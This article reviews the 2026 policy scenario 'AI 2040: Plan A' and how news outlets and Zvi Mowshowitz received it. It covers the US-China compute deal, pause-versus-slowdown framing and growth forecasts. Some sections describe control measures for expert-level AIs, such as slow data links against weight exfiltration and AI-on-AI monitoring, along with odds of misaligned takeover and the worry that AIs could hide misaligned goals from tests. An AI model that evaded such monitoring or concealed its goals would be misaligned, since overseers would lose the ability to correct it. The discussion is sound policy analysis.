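# Commentary and press reception of AI 2040: Plan A in summer 2026

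## What does AI 2040: Plan A propose?

AI 2040: Plan A is a policy scenario that the AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit research group, published on 9 July 2026. In it, the United States and China strike a deal to slow AI development and delay superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task, until 2040. The scenario has six authors: Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo. Press coverage tended to lead with Kokotajlo, the group's executive director, who used to work at OpenAI. But Larsen started the project and had the final say on its content, according to Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026), a column for the Japanese company TIMEWELL based on the 90-page PDF as it stood on 4 October 2026. The blogger Scott Alexander also wrote some passages. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), he explains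 that he stayed off the list of authors partly so that he could discuss the plan more freely.

The AI Futures Project was already well known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which forecast a fast race to superintelligence, with one ending in which the race continues and another in which it slows. *AI 2027* aimed at predictive accuracy and told readers not to take it as a recommendation. *AI 2040: Plan A* does recommend a course of action. On its opening page, the group writes that it doesn't expect governments to carry out the plan, but is predicting what would happen if they did. The group wrote the plan as a story to find out whether it would hold up when told in detail.

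The AI Futures Project wrote in its announcement that without a deal, superintelligence would arrive in 2030. The chapter on an unrestrained race puts it slightly later, in early 2031, after AI automates coding in early 2030 and overtakes top human experts late that year. By the time AI reaches superintelligence, AI software research runs 10,000 times as fast as today. AI 2040: Plan A calls this an intelligence explosion, meaning very rapid progress that results when AI does the research that improves AI. Not all the authors hold to the 2030 date, and Kokotajlo thinks events will probably move somewhat faster than in the scenario.

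### The choice in 2029

The story opens in 2027, when Congress passes an AI transparency law that changes little. AI is the dominant issue in the 2028 presidential election. In 2029 the new president has to choose a course on AI, and at this point AI 2040: Plan A sets out the main options, each labeled with a letter.

Plan A is a verified international deal that slows AI development. Under Plan B, the United States sabotages China's AI programme and uses the lead it gains to work on safety. Under Plan C, the leading AI company gives up part of its lead over competitors to do safety work, with no international deal. Plan D is a race at nearly full speed, with a small share of resources going to safety. Plan S shuts down advanced AI development.

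The authors think Plan D is the most likely. Five of them put its odds between 25% and 50%, and Plan A's between 3% and 15%, according to figures Hamamoto collected from the scenario's supplements. Lifland also estimated the chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from what people intended, if the United States attempted each plan from early 2029. He put it at 72% under Plan A, 50% under Plan B, 40% under Plan C and 25% under Plan D. He gave lower chances of what he calls a great future under every plan, including 42% under Plan A and 10% under Plan D. Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, but he is confident that Plan A is better than Plans B to D.

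His estimates leave out Plan S, which *AI 2040: Plan A* says might be better than Plan A. The concern is that a shutdown would collapse within a decade or so and the race would start again, with less safety research done in the meantime. In a passage reproduced in the newsletter post *Executive summary*, the paper says the choice between the two plans may depend on how optimistic one is about a lasting US-China deal and on one's view of technical alignment, the work of making an AI's goals match what people want.

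### The deal and the search for chips

In AI 2040: Plan A, the US president declares that the AI race must end and proposes cooperation to China. China accepts because it shares American fears of social upheaval, job loss and AI that escapes control, and because it fears what the United States might do if it reached superintelligence first. Alexander adds that an enforced tie suits China because it is losing the race at this point.

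The essay *Total research transparency would be nice* presents the result as an arms control deal in which the two countries regulate advanced AI jointly and neither has to worry that the other is cutting corners to get ahead. Neither trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if both would like to cheat. The plan therefore relies on compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run AI. Compute is easier to monitor than software, which can cross borders in seconds, because training a leading model takes huge numbers of specialised chips that come from a handful of factories and need conspicuous amounts of electricity.

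Alexander breaks verification into three steps. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the chips that already exist, and then ensure that all of them go to licensed data centres that each side can audit. The search starts with companies that bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, a unit based on a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Within a year it covers every company with more than 0.001% of the world's compute, about 2,800 H100-equivalents. Analysts from many countries review the declarations, and each side sends inspectors to the other's sites.

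In AI 2040: Plan A, investigators cannot trace about 1% of chip sales, mostly because smugglers kept no record of their customers or because the chips are out of service. They later find half of these chips in data centres visible in satellite images. To find the rest, the governments offer cash and legal amnesty to anyone who comes forward. The often-repeated figure that inspectors could track 98.5% of existing chips comes from Alexander's post. In the scenario itself, each side is confident by the end of 2029 that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI compute.

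While the search goes on, both countries stop all new training runs, which produce new models. They may continue inference, which means running existing models, and technicians fit the data centres with devices that confirm no new training is under way. By the end of the year most of the world has joined the agreement, and the members call themselves the Consortium.

### Slow progress in the open, 2030 to 2035

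Under Plan A, AI research restarts in 2030 according to four principles. The first is to buy time by slowing down whenever the Consortium lacks high confidence in safety. The plan limits how capable AI may be, and in Alexander's description the United States and China raise that limit at the same time and at the same rate.

The second principle is total research transparency. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, explains that companies publish their training code and algorithms but keep their model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and some of their data secret. What customers do with AI also stays private. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, Kokotajlo argues that open research would speed up safety science, expose dangerous practices and hidden biases, and make the agreement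 easier to enforce. The countries in the deal can still agree to ban a published algorithm they consider unsafe. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives the example of a ban on models that reason in a form people cannot read.

Diffusion, the third principle, follows largely from the second. Once the methods are public and the pace is slow, a company with enough money can buy chips and build a leading model, so dozens of companies around the world catch up with the front-runners. Government quotas give the United States 35% of compute and robots, China 20% and everyone else 45%.

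The fourth principle, reversibility, explains why the stock of AI chips grows enormously in a plan for slowing down. AI can improve through better algorithms or more compute, and the Consortium steers companies towards compute because a government can switch off a data centre, but nobody can recall a leaked algorithm. Extra compute also lets companies use safer but less efficient methods to reach the same capability. By 2034 the world has 60 billion H100-equivalents. That is roughly 200 times the stock at the time of the chip search, which the search's threshold implies was about 280 million.

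This creates a compute overhang, a stock of chips that would make progress faster if the slowdown ended. The authors call it "dry tinder", and their answer is mutually assured compute destruction, which is meant to leave neither country anything to gain from breaking the deal, because the chips would be destroyed. China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, so that each country's chips are within easy reach of its rival's forces. If the deal fails, the Americans and Canadians move to seize the Chinese sites, and China destroys the chips before they can. The roles are reversed in Mongolia. In September the group added a one-page summary for policymakers, quoted by Hamamoto, that recommends self-destruct switches on the data centres. Once the new sites are gone, the two countries are left with smaller reserves of chips, which *Five counterintuitive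 insights from Plan A* would set in proportion to the balance of power before the deal.

### The stop in 2035 and the handover in 2040

By 2035 AI matches or surpasses the top human experts in every field, and the Consortium then stops raising the limit on AI capability. Companies keep using vast numbers of AIs at this level, many of them for alignment research. Plan A does not assume that these systems are trustworthy, so safety at first depends on control, which means keeping the AIs where they could do little harm even if they wanted to. In Alexander's account, the data links out of the data centres are so slow that smuggling out a model's weights would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries watch everything the systems do and report anything suspicious to human monitors, and teams of people and AIs keep trying to break the safeguards.

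Control would fail against a superintelligence, so the Consortium needs AIs it can trust before going further. The chapter for 2038 is titled "AI Alignment Is Now a Science", and the next is "Beginning to Trust AIs". In 2040 regulators loosen the limits step by step, institutions hand over so much to AIs that humans could no longer shut them all down, and a careful advance to superintelligence begins. Alexander says elected and other human leaders still make policy, while AIs hold final authority over such things as nuclear weapons, mainly to block coups and unprovoked launches. He also says the AIs move on to superintelligence soon after the handover only for the sake of the narrative, and that he would give them until 2100 if they judged they needed that long to be sure.

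The scenario in AI 2040: Plan A contains both a pause, which halts the development of more capable AI for a set time or until a condition is met, and a slowdown, in which development continues at a deliberately limited pace.

| Period | AI development | Most capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | Halt to new training runs; existing models stay in use | The level companies have already reached |
| 2030 to 2035 | Slowdown under a rising ceiling | Climbs through the human range |
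| 2035 to 2040 | Halt to further gains in capability; use and safety research continue | Top human expert in every field |
| From 2040 | Careful development resumes | Heading for superintelligence |

The first halt lasts about a year and comes just before AI would have automated coding. The second lasts five years in the story, and Hamamoto describes it as time set aside for alignment research. Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim was to spread development over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. Semafor called the proposal a temporary pause.

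### Growth, the dividend and jobs

In the scenario, the economy grows quickly even though AI development is slow. Real growth is about 50% in 2032, compared with the American economy's usual 3% or so a year. The 50% figure also appears in the Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions*, a newsletter on AI economics. Alexander writes of double-digit and even triple-digit yearly growth. A footnote in the scenario, which a reader quotes under the AI Futures Project's announcement, has world output growing roughly 200-fold during the 2030s, or about 70% a year on average. These figures come from the authors' own economic model. They say they are unsure of the numbers and confident only that AI will transform the economy.

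In AI 2040: Plan A, AIs and robots do about 20% of all work by value in 2032 and about 85% in 2035. To share the proceeds, the US government charges fees for permits to run compute and robots and pays most of the money to every American adult as a citizen's dividend. In the October text, the dividend starts at $45,000 a person in 2032, reaches about $1 million in 2035, and by 2040 guarantees a minimum income of $10 million, all in 2025 dollars. People in other countries get far less, on average $1,200 in 2032 and $9,000 in 2035, which Plan A calls a concession to political reality. It also predicts that goods and mental work will become very cheap and land more expensive, so the sums do not translate directly into present-day living standards.

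These amounts have changed since the launch. Alexander's release-day post lists $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035. Hamamoto gave the same figures in July, then corrected them to match the later text. Reviewers in July and August may therefore have seen different dividend figures from those in the current version.

In the scenario, most people stop working for pay. The employment rate, the share of people who have jobs, falls from 52% in 2033 to 17% in 2038. In July, James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, read it as dropping to 12% by the end of the decade. The two figures are consistent if the rate keeps falling after 2038. Hamamoto first reported the criticism as being about 12% unemployment, then corrected this to an employment rate of around 12%, which would leave nearly nine in ten people without a job.

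## How did news outlets summarise the plan, and is it a pause?

AI 2040: Plan A came out without an executive summary. The AI Futures Project warned in its announcement that summaries "don't really do it justice", because the whole point was to work things out step by step. A reader who posted *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* disagreed and thought people who ought to read the scenario would skip it because of its length.

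The closest thing to an official summary in July was a sentence on the scenario's opening page, where the AI Futures Project writes that humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public, lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders and enters a regime of mutually assured compute destruction. The sentence omits the economic boom and the five years from 2035 in which AI stops getting more capable. Some journalists wrote that Plan A would slow AI down, some that it would pause AI and some that it would delay superintelligence, which are not quite the same policy.

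### "Slow everything down"

Axios saw the scenario before publication and ran its preview on 9 July, the day of the launch. The reporter, Ashley Gold, opened by summarising the group's recommendation as "slow everything down". She then wrote that the group wanted to delay superintelligence to 2040 by slowing research, forcing AI companies to be more open, and spreading power across more companies and countries.

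Gold interviewed Kokotajlo and Larsen. Kokotajlo argued that a delay would give society more time to prepare for superintelligence and solve the problems it brings. He also said companies should publish everything except their model weights so that outsiders could check their work. Gold noted that Congress was gridlocked, relations with China were tense, and the Trump administration had only recently accepted the idea of AI safety. Kokotajlo replied that it is still good to recommend the right thing to an audience that probably won't listen.

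Most of this is accurate. Gold correctly gives the date, the verified deal with China, and the openness rule with its exception for weights, and the three methods she lists closely follow Plan A's opening sentence. But the word "everything" is misleading. Plan A slows the rise in what AI can do, but not the building of chips, robots or data centres, or the economy, which grows by about 50% in 2032 alone. Gold mentions none of that growth. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), allowed that her opening line is "not technically wrong" but thought it invited an obvious misreading.

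Two smaller points in the Axios preview could also mislead. It lists massive job loss among the problems that a slower timeline can blunt. In the scenario, most Americans lose their paid work anyway, and the citizen's dividend protects them. According to the preview, the researchers also say that people can't stave off superintelligence, only slow it down. The authors are less sure, since they think Plan S, the full shutdown, might be better than their own recommendation.

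### A "temporary pause"

Semafor's columnist wrote the next day that the group wanted the United States and China to cooperate on "a temporary pause of frontier AI research" for "a couple of years" while the industry built some scaffolding around safe development. The columnist interviewed Kokotajlo and also described the plan's economics, which Axios had left out.

Semafor described the economics of Plan A correctly. Its column said the plan was "far from anti-AI propaganda", contained enough acceleration to produce unprecedented growth, and rejected the idea that replacing human labour must lead to economic ruin. It quoted Kokotajlo as saying "We're not exactly de-growthers" and reported his view that people who want the abundance must first avoid the risks.

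The column is weaker on how the plan would work. Its only date for superintelligence is the one in the scenario's title. It does not mention that companies would have to publish their research, and on verification it refers only to "pretty far-out ways" of stopping China and others from cheating, without describing any. It also describes *AI 2027* as a story in which humanity doesn't survive, although that scenario had two endings and everyone dies in only one of them.

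The most serious slip is "a couple of years", which matches nothing in the timetable. The halt to new training runs in 2029 lasts about a year, and the later halt to capability gains lasts five. The phrase may refer to the first halt, since the column says the pause is for building scaffolding, which fits the year in which technicians install monitoring equipment. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander also estimates that the verification technology would take one to two years to get ready. But a reader who knew only the column would picture a short break, after which AI development goes on much as before.

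### Growth as a selling point

Semafor's column combined reporting with argument. It claimed that even if frontier development stopped today, existing AI could drive years of innovation and growth, given more data centres, so safety and growth need not conflict. The columnist complained that the plan's politics read like a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside personal interest and greed. Many others made the same complaint about the deal with China. The columnist also wondered whether optimism about prosperity would make "a better sales pitch" than fear, which the AI safety movement had relied on, most visibly in *AI 2027*.

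Kokotajlo agrees with at least part of the economic claim. In their write-up of his 80,000 Hours interview, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report his view that freezing AI at today's level would still produce a transformation on the scale of the internet, spread over 20 years. The growth in Plan A is far larger, because the boom of the 2030s comes from AI that reaches the level of top experts, along with vast numbers of new chips and robots. The column supports the plan's growth with an argument about present-day AI, which could not produce that growth.

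When the columnist asked Kokotajlo about persuasion, he said the aim had been careful analysis. He expected to "tick off a lot of people due to clumsy framing" and hoped that savvier people would turn the ideas into something more inspiring. The scenario fits that answer, since it puts Chinese data centres in Canada, an idea no one would include in a campaign leaflet. But on the opening page, the AI Futures Project also says it wants to "advocate for something that is actually good" and calls the plan a positive vision.

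Alexander had also made the optimistic pitch already. In *Introducing Plan A*, published on launch day, he told the economist Tyler Cowen, the investor Marc Andreessen and other enthusiasts for fast progress that the plan's slow world would outpace their fast one. He said those hoping for double-digit growth in the 2030s would get triple-digit growth, and those hoping for a cure for cancer by 2050 would get it by 2035. Unlike Semafor, he made the argument conditional, writing that if AI is only going to produce a few impressive inventions in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything and the argument doesn't matter.

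It is unclear whether the growth figures help sell the plan. Mowshowitz thinks the authors kept the numbers because they believe them. He also thinks the scenario would probably have spread better with less growth, which is nearly the opposite of the columnist's advice. Neither cites any test of the message on readers.

### Fuller accounts

The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, covered the scenario later in July in *AISN #77*, an issue of its newsletter for readers without a technical background. The issue included no interviews or verdict, but it gave the most complete short account of how the plan would work. It described the two halts in training, the period between them when training resumes in public view under negotiated rules, and the handover to AIs in 2040. It also explained mutually assured compute destruction, which it compared to the deterrence proposals in an earlier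 paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*.

The Center for AI Safety newsletter's summary is weakest on the economy. The Center correctly states that AI "transforms the economy" and that the regime caps the production of chips and robots, but readers would hardly guess from "capped" that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 200-fold in five years. The newsletter also omits that superintelligence would otherwise have arrived around 2030, so readers cannot work out how long the delay is.

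Rodriguez and Cox, by contrast, put growth in their introduction. They describe a slowdown that would "feel faster than any period in human history", with the economy roughly doubling every year. This is somewhat faster than in the scenario, where output grows about 200-fold over the 2030s, because ten years of doubling would multiply it about 1,000-fold. Governments in the scenario cap yearly growth at a doubling, which may be the source of the claim. Rodriguez and Cox also report that only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036 or 2037, whereas the scenario's employment rate is still 17% in 2038.

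The legal and national security site Lawfare released a podcast interview with Kokotajlo on 7 August. Its host, Kevin Frazier, introduced the scenario as a set of recommendations for how to "delay superintelligence" and prevent a race through research transparency. His introduction gave no dates, but the interview put superintelligence at 2030 without a deal and 2040 with one.

| Account | Date (2026) | Verb | Length of delay stated | Transparency | Verification | Continued growth |
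|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios | 9 July | Slow, delay | To 2040; about a decade | Yes | Named, not explained | No |
| Semafor | 10 July | Pause | "A couple of years" | No | Alluded to | Yes, prominently |
| Center for AI Safety | July | Halt, pause | Halts of 2029–30 and 2035–40; no total | Yes | Yes, as the centre of the plan | Only that AI transforms the economy |
| Rodriguez and Cox | Recorded 27–28 July | Slow down, pause | To 2040; roughly a decade | Yes | Yes | Yes, prominently |
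| Lawfare, host's introduction | 7 August | Delay | None | Yes | No | No |

Of the two news outlets, Axios covered the plan's openness and 2040 date but not growth, while Semafor covered growth but not openness. *The 90-Page Plan to Delay Superintelligent AI Until 2040*, on the business blog SmarterX, was closer to the Axios summary. It described the delay, the "verified slowdown" and the published research, but not the growth.

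### Does the timetable contain a pause?

Plan A contains two pauses, beginning in 2029 and 2035, with a slowdown between them. During the slowdown, AI goes from just short of automating coding to matching or beating the best human experts in every field, which is more progress than the word "pause" suggests.

Roughly half of the delay under Plan A comes from a pause in the strict sense. In the chapter on an unrestrained race, AI overtakes top human experts late in 2030 and becomes superintelligent early in 2031. Under Plan A, it reaches expert level in 2035 and starts towards superintelligence in 2040. The first halt and the slow climb after it delay expert-level AI by four or five years, and the second halt adds another five. "Slow" describes the first four or five years of delay. Of the three verbs, only "delay" covers the whole period, though it doesn't describe the method.

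Even the second pause is narrower than the "pause of frontier AI research" Semafor described, because it stops only gains in capability. Companies keep using expert-level AI, and according to Rodriguez and Cox, the number of these AIs doubles once or twice a year.

Rodriguez and Cox report that the second pause also has no fixed end, since Plan A lets it continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. The story has alignment solved in 2040, but a summary that gives the pause a set length wrongly treats that date as a deadline. People close to the project also give it a length. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander says that the expert-level AIs will work on alignment for the next ten years or so, starting in the mid-2030s, and a few paragraphs later puts the handover at around 2040.

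Kokotajlo himself told Lawfare that the plan is hard to put into a slogan. He tried "verified slowdown" and "transparent, cautious scale-up". The first describes AI slowing down and the second describes it growing, and both are true of the years from 2030 to 2035. He also distinguished two kinds of delay that the scenario combines. A government can slow progress directly, or it can require something for its own sake, such as openness or a safety standard, which slows companies as a side effect. Much of Plan A is of the second kind, and people would not ordinarily call a safety standard a pause.

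In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander describes the policy as going as fast as possible without compromising on safety. One reason he gives for not going slower is that inspectors would never find a small share of chips. He reports the authors' estimate that a secret project using those chips would need somewhat more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion, so the countries in the deal cannot wait much longer than that.

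### Tabarrok against Larsen

The argument over the word "pause" was sharpest on X, in an exchange between the economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok and Larsen that Mowshowitz quotes in full. Tabarrok opened by asking whether the best plan was still to "pause and let us figure out what to do". He thought events had undermined whatever credibility that policy once had. He asked what anyone could have worked out during a pause in 2023 about making Mythos safe, referring to an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. He argued that alignment had progressed alongside capability, and he expected this to continue by default because customers want AI that does what they ask.

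His last point was that people should not make big sacrifices of property rights, or give new institutions a lot of power, without an extremely clear vision of both the risks and the solutions. He argued that not knowing what to do and wanting time to find out did not justify slowing an important technology, and would not win over the world either. Cowen reposted the comment.

Larsen answered that this was not the plan, and asked whether Tabarrok had read it. He wrote that Plan A recommends scaling quickly to AIs as capable as top human experts and only then pausing, while AI is already transforming the world. Tabarrok replied that the plan's number one recommendation is "Buy Time", and that its major feature is more time to organise research that might "perhaps someday" solve the risks its authors see.

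The text gives Tabarrok some support, since "Buy time" is the first of the plan's four principles. Its authors do not have a solution to alignment, and the five years after 2035 are meant to give somebody time to find one. Larsen's reply also slightly oversimplified the plan, because "Only then" leaves out the halt of 2029. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, an admiring piece, describes that halt but omits the one in 2035.

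"Quickly" also needs qualifying. On the scenario's opening page, the AI Futures Project describes companies "scaling slowly and safely together" over the same years. Five years is quick compared with any earlier technology, but slow compared with the race the authors expect without a deal, in which AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence in about a year.

On the main issue, however, Larsen is right. Tabarrok was attacking a proposal to stop now and think, which Plan A doesn't make. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox wrote up, Kokotajlo explained "buy time" as AI research at a more regular pace, with progress every year. The question about 2023 is a good objection to pausing early, when researchers have only weak AI to study and to help them. The authors appear to share this worry, since Plan A puts the long pause at the point where AI can do the research itself. Kokotajlo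 doubted that even a decade would be enough if only humans were doing the work. With a billion trustworthy AI researchers thinking at 100 times human speed, he thought a few years could plausibly be enough. Tabarrok's comment doesn't address the separate and hard question of whether anyone could trust those AIs.

The two mainly disagree over Tabarrok's demand for a clear solution in advance. Tabarrok expects ordinary commercial incentives to keep producing alignment, so he thinks a delay would do a lot of harm and little good. Kokotajlo expects some failures to stay hidden until it is too late, because a capable AI with the wrong goals might conceal them, and a company cannot fix a fault that its tests don't reveal. Someone who believes this will want more time even without knowing exactly how to use it.

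Mowshowitz sided with Larsen and called Tabarrok's comment the polite version of a standard dismissal. He also objected to the claim about credibility, since actual slowdowns had just followed the release of Mythos. Those slowdowns did happen, but they were small. In its issue covering Plan A, the Center for AI Safety reported that OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the US government's request, and had released it to the public about two weeks after announcing that it was working with the government on the model's cybersecurity risks. That is evidence that a government will briefly hold back a release, but it is little guide to whether a halt could last years.

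### Which points survived

Mowshowitz had expected trouble of this kind. Most people who discussed Plan A would not read it, he wrote, and would boil it down to a few sentences. He listed the five points that he thought would get most of the attention, in descending order:

1. The world should slow down AI development.
2. To do that, it should make a deal with China.
3. Governments should monitor the major sources of compute.
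4. They should use mutually assured compute destruction.
5. Things will still happen very fast, with superintelligence by 2040 and vast economic growth before it.

The first two predictions were right. All five accounts in the table say that AI or superintelligence should come more slowly, and all five mention China. The first prediction was easy to make, because Mowshowitz was already quoting the opening line from Axios. The third was only partly right. Both news outlets conveyed that the countries would check on each other, but neither explained that they would do it by tracking chips and inspecting data centres. Readers had to go to the newsletter or one of the podcasts for that.

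In the press, the fifth point, growth, got more attention than the fourth, the plan for countries to destroy each other's data centres. Growth was the core of the Semafor column, and neither Semafor nor Axios mentioned the data centre plan. But the list was about what people would discuss, and compute destruction did attract attention among people who had read the scenario. Frazier asked about it by name on Lawfare, and one critic quoted by Mowshowitz could not see Canadian voters accepting the argument that they should host thousands of Chinese data centres because Canada is a soft target.

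The list leaves out research transparency. Every account in the table except the Semafor column mentions it, so it was reported more widely than either of the last two points. Kokotajlo, talking to Lawfare, called it "the foundation of the deal".

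## Where did Zvi Mowshowitz agree and disagree with the plan?

Zvi Mowshowitz writes *Don't Worry About the Vase*, a newsletter that covers AI in five or more long posts a week. He wrote about Plan A twice in summer 2026, and the two pieces are easy to confuse.

The first was AI #176, an issue of his weekly round-up that he split in two because so much had happened. *AI #176 Part 1* (2026), published on 9 July, does not discuss the plan. *AI #176 Part 2* (2026) followed a day later under the title "Plan B", apparently a joke, since it has nothing to do with the Plan B in the scenario. Near the top, Mowshowitz says he isn't covering Plan A yet and promises full coverage soon. He does not endorse all the plan's recommendations or predictions, but he does endorse reading it and taking it seriously. He gives no reasons. A reader wrote the detailed attack on the plan that appears in the comments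 under Part 2.

In his long post, *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz recommends the scenario to most of his readers but writes, "I am not endorsing Plan A." He isn't suggesting that anyone enact the plan as written, because it still needs a lot of work and could go wrong in many ways, but he wants people to do that work.

Most of Mowshowitz's post consists of other people's objections and his answers, so views he rejects can be attributed to him. Aventine's *Newsletter / Issue No. 81* (2026) cites criticism "rounded up by" Mowshowitz, including the argument that Plan A violates the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments. The wording is accurate, but few readers would guess from it that he argues against that criticism at length.

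### What he accepts

Mowshowitz thinks superintelligence is probably coming soon, and he largely accepts the technological picture behind the plan. He concludes from it that by default everyone probably dies, and that none of the known light-touch measures helps much. He therefore thinks any solution will mean giving up something that people hold sacred.

Mowshowitz said much the same in a podcast interview recorded on 4 August, The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison* (2026). Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, had just written that with even moderate prudence, things would probably go extraordinarily well. Mowshowitz thought instead that even if people did everything basically right, the odds of things going badly would be large unless countries cooperated to a degree he called "reasonably unprecedented".

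His support for burdensome coordination depends on this forecast. He writes that people who don't expect superintelligence soon should oppose Plan A and say so plainly, and that carrying it out would be a very large mistake if superintelligence wasn't going to arrive before 2050. He also doesn't think the plan's burdens are obviously small enough for it to serve as insurance for people who are unsure. One reader replied that a pause could still be worth having to prevent mass cyberattacks by AI that falls well short of superintelligence. That is a fair argument for a short pause, but it would hardly justify a decade of limits on chips and robots.

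In the August interview, Mowshowitz also offered a thought experiment about delay. Suppose that in 2020 someone had offered you a much lower risk of catastrophe in exchange for only ever using models three months behind the frontier. He thinks you would readily accept, because you would get the same future three months later. This argument works well for a three-month delay, but Plan A delays superintelligence by ten years, so the trade needs either a very large reduction in risk or the rapid growth that the authors expect along the way.

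### His own reservations

In the long post, Mowshowitz reduces the most common criticisms to ten, in wording he doesn't expect the critics to recognise as their own. He notes that many of them are symmetrical and takes this as a sign that the scenario gets something right. This is weak evidence, because a plan can be both too slow for politicians and too fast for safety. The objections that America would never do it and that China would never do it also don't cancel out, because the deal needs both countries.

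Mowshowitz agrees with the critics that the economic forecasts are too optimistic, though he doesn't find them crazy. He thinks the strongest critique is that diffusion, the spread of AI through the wider economy, could be much slower than in the scenario. But he agrees with the journalist Shakeel Hashim that slower diffusion would make little difference to the recommendations. He also thinks diffusion won't remain an obstacle for long once AI is sufficiently advanced. A reader who works on AI deployments asked how long he meant, arguing that liability, procurement and organisational inertia don't disappear because a model gets smarter, and that new firms have historically taken decades to displace old ones.

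Lower growth might matter more than Mowshowitz allows. He reports that the authors count on "a dividend of sorts" to help keep the agreement stable. Much lower growth would shrink that dividend and make the agreement less stable. But slower diffusion would also mean fewer lost jobs to compensate for, so the net effect is hard to judge. The argument for slowing down doesn't depend on 50% growth, though people may need some of that growth to put up with the slowdown for ten years.

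Mowshowitz would also prefer a slower handover to AIs than the one in the story. He says the authors would prefer this too, as would Richard Ngo, a researcher who helped improve the plan before publication, so this is barely a disagreement. He also thinks the whole timetable would be better if it were slower, within the limits of what governments can achieve.

Some critics raise a more serious doubt, which is that the plan wouldn't work at all. They think that alignment is too hard or that the technical measures would fail, and that only a full pause will do. Mowshowitz calls this a strong objection and a topic for healthy debate. He thinks the better version of it is that Plan A turns a loss into a win in too few possible worlds. He agrees with a commentator who writes as Topynate that the plan makes sense only if alignment is hard enough to require it but easy enough to solve before the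 deal breaks down.

In a comment on the LessWrong copy of the post, someone replying on behalf of the plan estimated about a 50% chance that the deal would collapse or seriously degrade before 2040. LessWrong is a forum popular with AI safety researchers. Mowshowitz doesn't say how likely he thinks Plan A is to succeed.

### Treating AIs as adversaries

Mowshowitz's remaining reservation is about alignment. He thinks AI 2040: Plan A treats it as a technical problem and a control problem, in which people have to build AIs they can trust. He is also interested in what he calls cooperative alignment, the idea that whether AIs cooperate with people depends largely on how people choose to treat them. He says Plan A addresses this only by considering how to make deals with AIs that are already misaligned. He worries that parts of the plan seem to reward misaligned AIs more than aligned ones.

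Mowshowitz doesn't think this changes the central strategy, because people could switch to a cooperative approach during the slowdown if it turned out to be better. But he thinks the scenario's attitude would be a serious mistake in real alignment work.

John Wittle, whom Mowshowitz quotes, takes the complaint much further. Wittle first objected that the humans make no attempt to give the AIs real standing, and that the AIs then take it without any conflict, which Wittle found very unlikely. Wittle wrote that the scenario had a great deal about making the AIs trustworthy and nothing about humans being trustworthy to the AIs. After rereading it more carefully, Wittle concluded that the humans treat the AIs as hostile adversaries until the end. Wittle's argument comes from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It holds that forcing cooperation into another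 mind is itself a defection, or refusal to cooperate, and that a moral agent doesn't go on cooperating with someone who defects. Wittle thought the remedy would be simple, take few resources and not reduce human control.

Mowshowitz replied that he sees the game theory differently. He argued that humans have no leverage after the handover to the AIs of 2040, so whether they cooperate from then on is irrelevant. He considers the question more one of decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, but declined to explain his view of it.

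In August, Mowshowitz told The Cognitive Revolution that as Claude models become more advanced, their choices look more like functional decision theory and less like causal decision theory. An agent following causal decision theory considers only what its action will cause, so it has no reason to repay people who can no longer do anything for it. An agent following functional decision theory chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision process everywhere, including in other people's predictions of it. Such an agent might repay earlier good treatment if people had treated it well because they expected it to do so. Mowshowitz didn't apply this to Plan A in his reply, and it would be a weak basis for a handover.

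His reply also covers only the period after the handover. Most of Wittle's complaint is about the decade before it, when humans have plenty of leverage and the AIs are learning how people use it. Wittle also overstates the case. The scenario has a chapter called "Beginning to Trust AIs" before the handover, and a commenter on the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* (2026) points to an appendix on AI welfare. But the same commenter says the appendix places AI welfare inside the larger control system. The scenario also makes AIs earn human trust by passing tests, without requiring humans to earn the AIs' trust.

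### Who steers?

Mowshowitz thinks two broad objections lie behind much of the criticism. One is disbelief in superintelligence, and the other is that a collective power to steer the future is dangerous in itself, because someone will abuse it.

His answer to the second is that either humans can collectively steer the future, through governments or through private people and organisations, or competition decides it. If competition decides, people and institutions hand more and more over to AIs because anyone who refuses gets left behind, and the AIs are soon in charge without having used deception or violence. Mowshowitz calls this the good version and thinks it would be irreversible. He grants that a mostly hands-off approach has worked very well for past technologies, but he doesn't expect it to work for one that can outcompete people at everything. He adds that people who refuse to prepare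 good tools for steering will use worse ones in a crisis.

In August he described the same dilemma as a choice of poisons. If power is concentrated, those who hold it don't have to match a more ruthless competitor and can keep parts of life off limits to AI, but a particular group of people then makes the decisions, whereas nobody makes them if power is dispersed. He said people who understand the danger of concentrated power tend to reject it and hope superintelligence isn't real, without noticing that they have ruled out every solution to the danger of dispersed power. He thought solving alignment would not be enough, because superintelligences that do exactly what their owners want could still compete for resources until ordinary humans lost out.

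The dilemma is useful against anyone who objects to all collective control, but it settles little about Plan A, because people can steer to different degrees and by different means. Mowshowitz prefers strict liability, under which a developer is legally responsible for the harm its AI causes, however careful it was. He firmly opposes laws that dictate training techniques because he thinks governments are too slow to undo a bad requirement. That view is in tension with Plan A, which lets member countries ban an algorithm they consider unsafe. He acknowledges that the objection to steering has little to do with the particular steering in Plan A.

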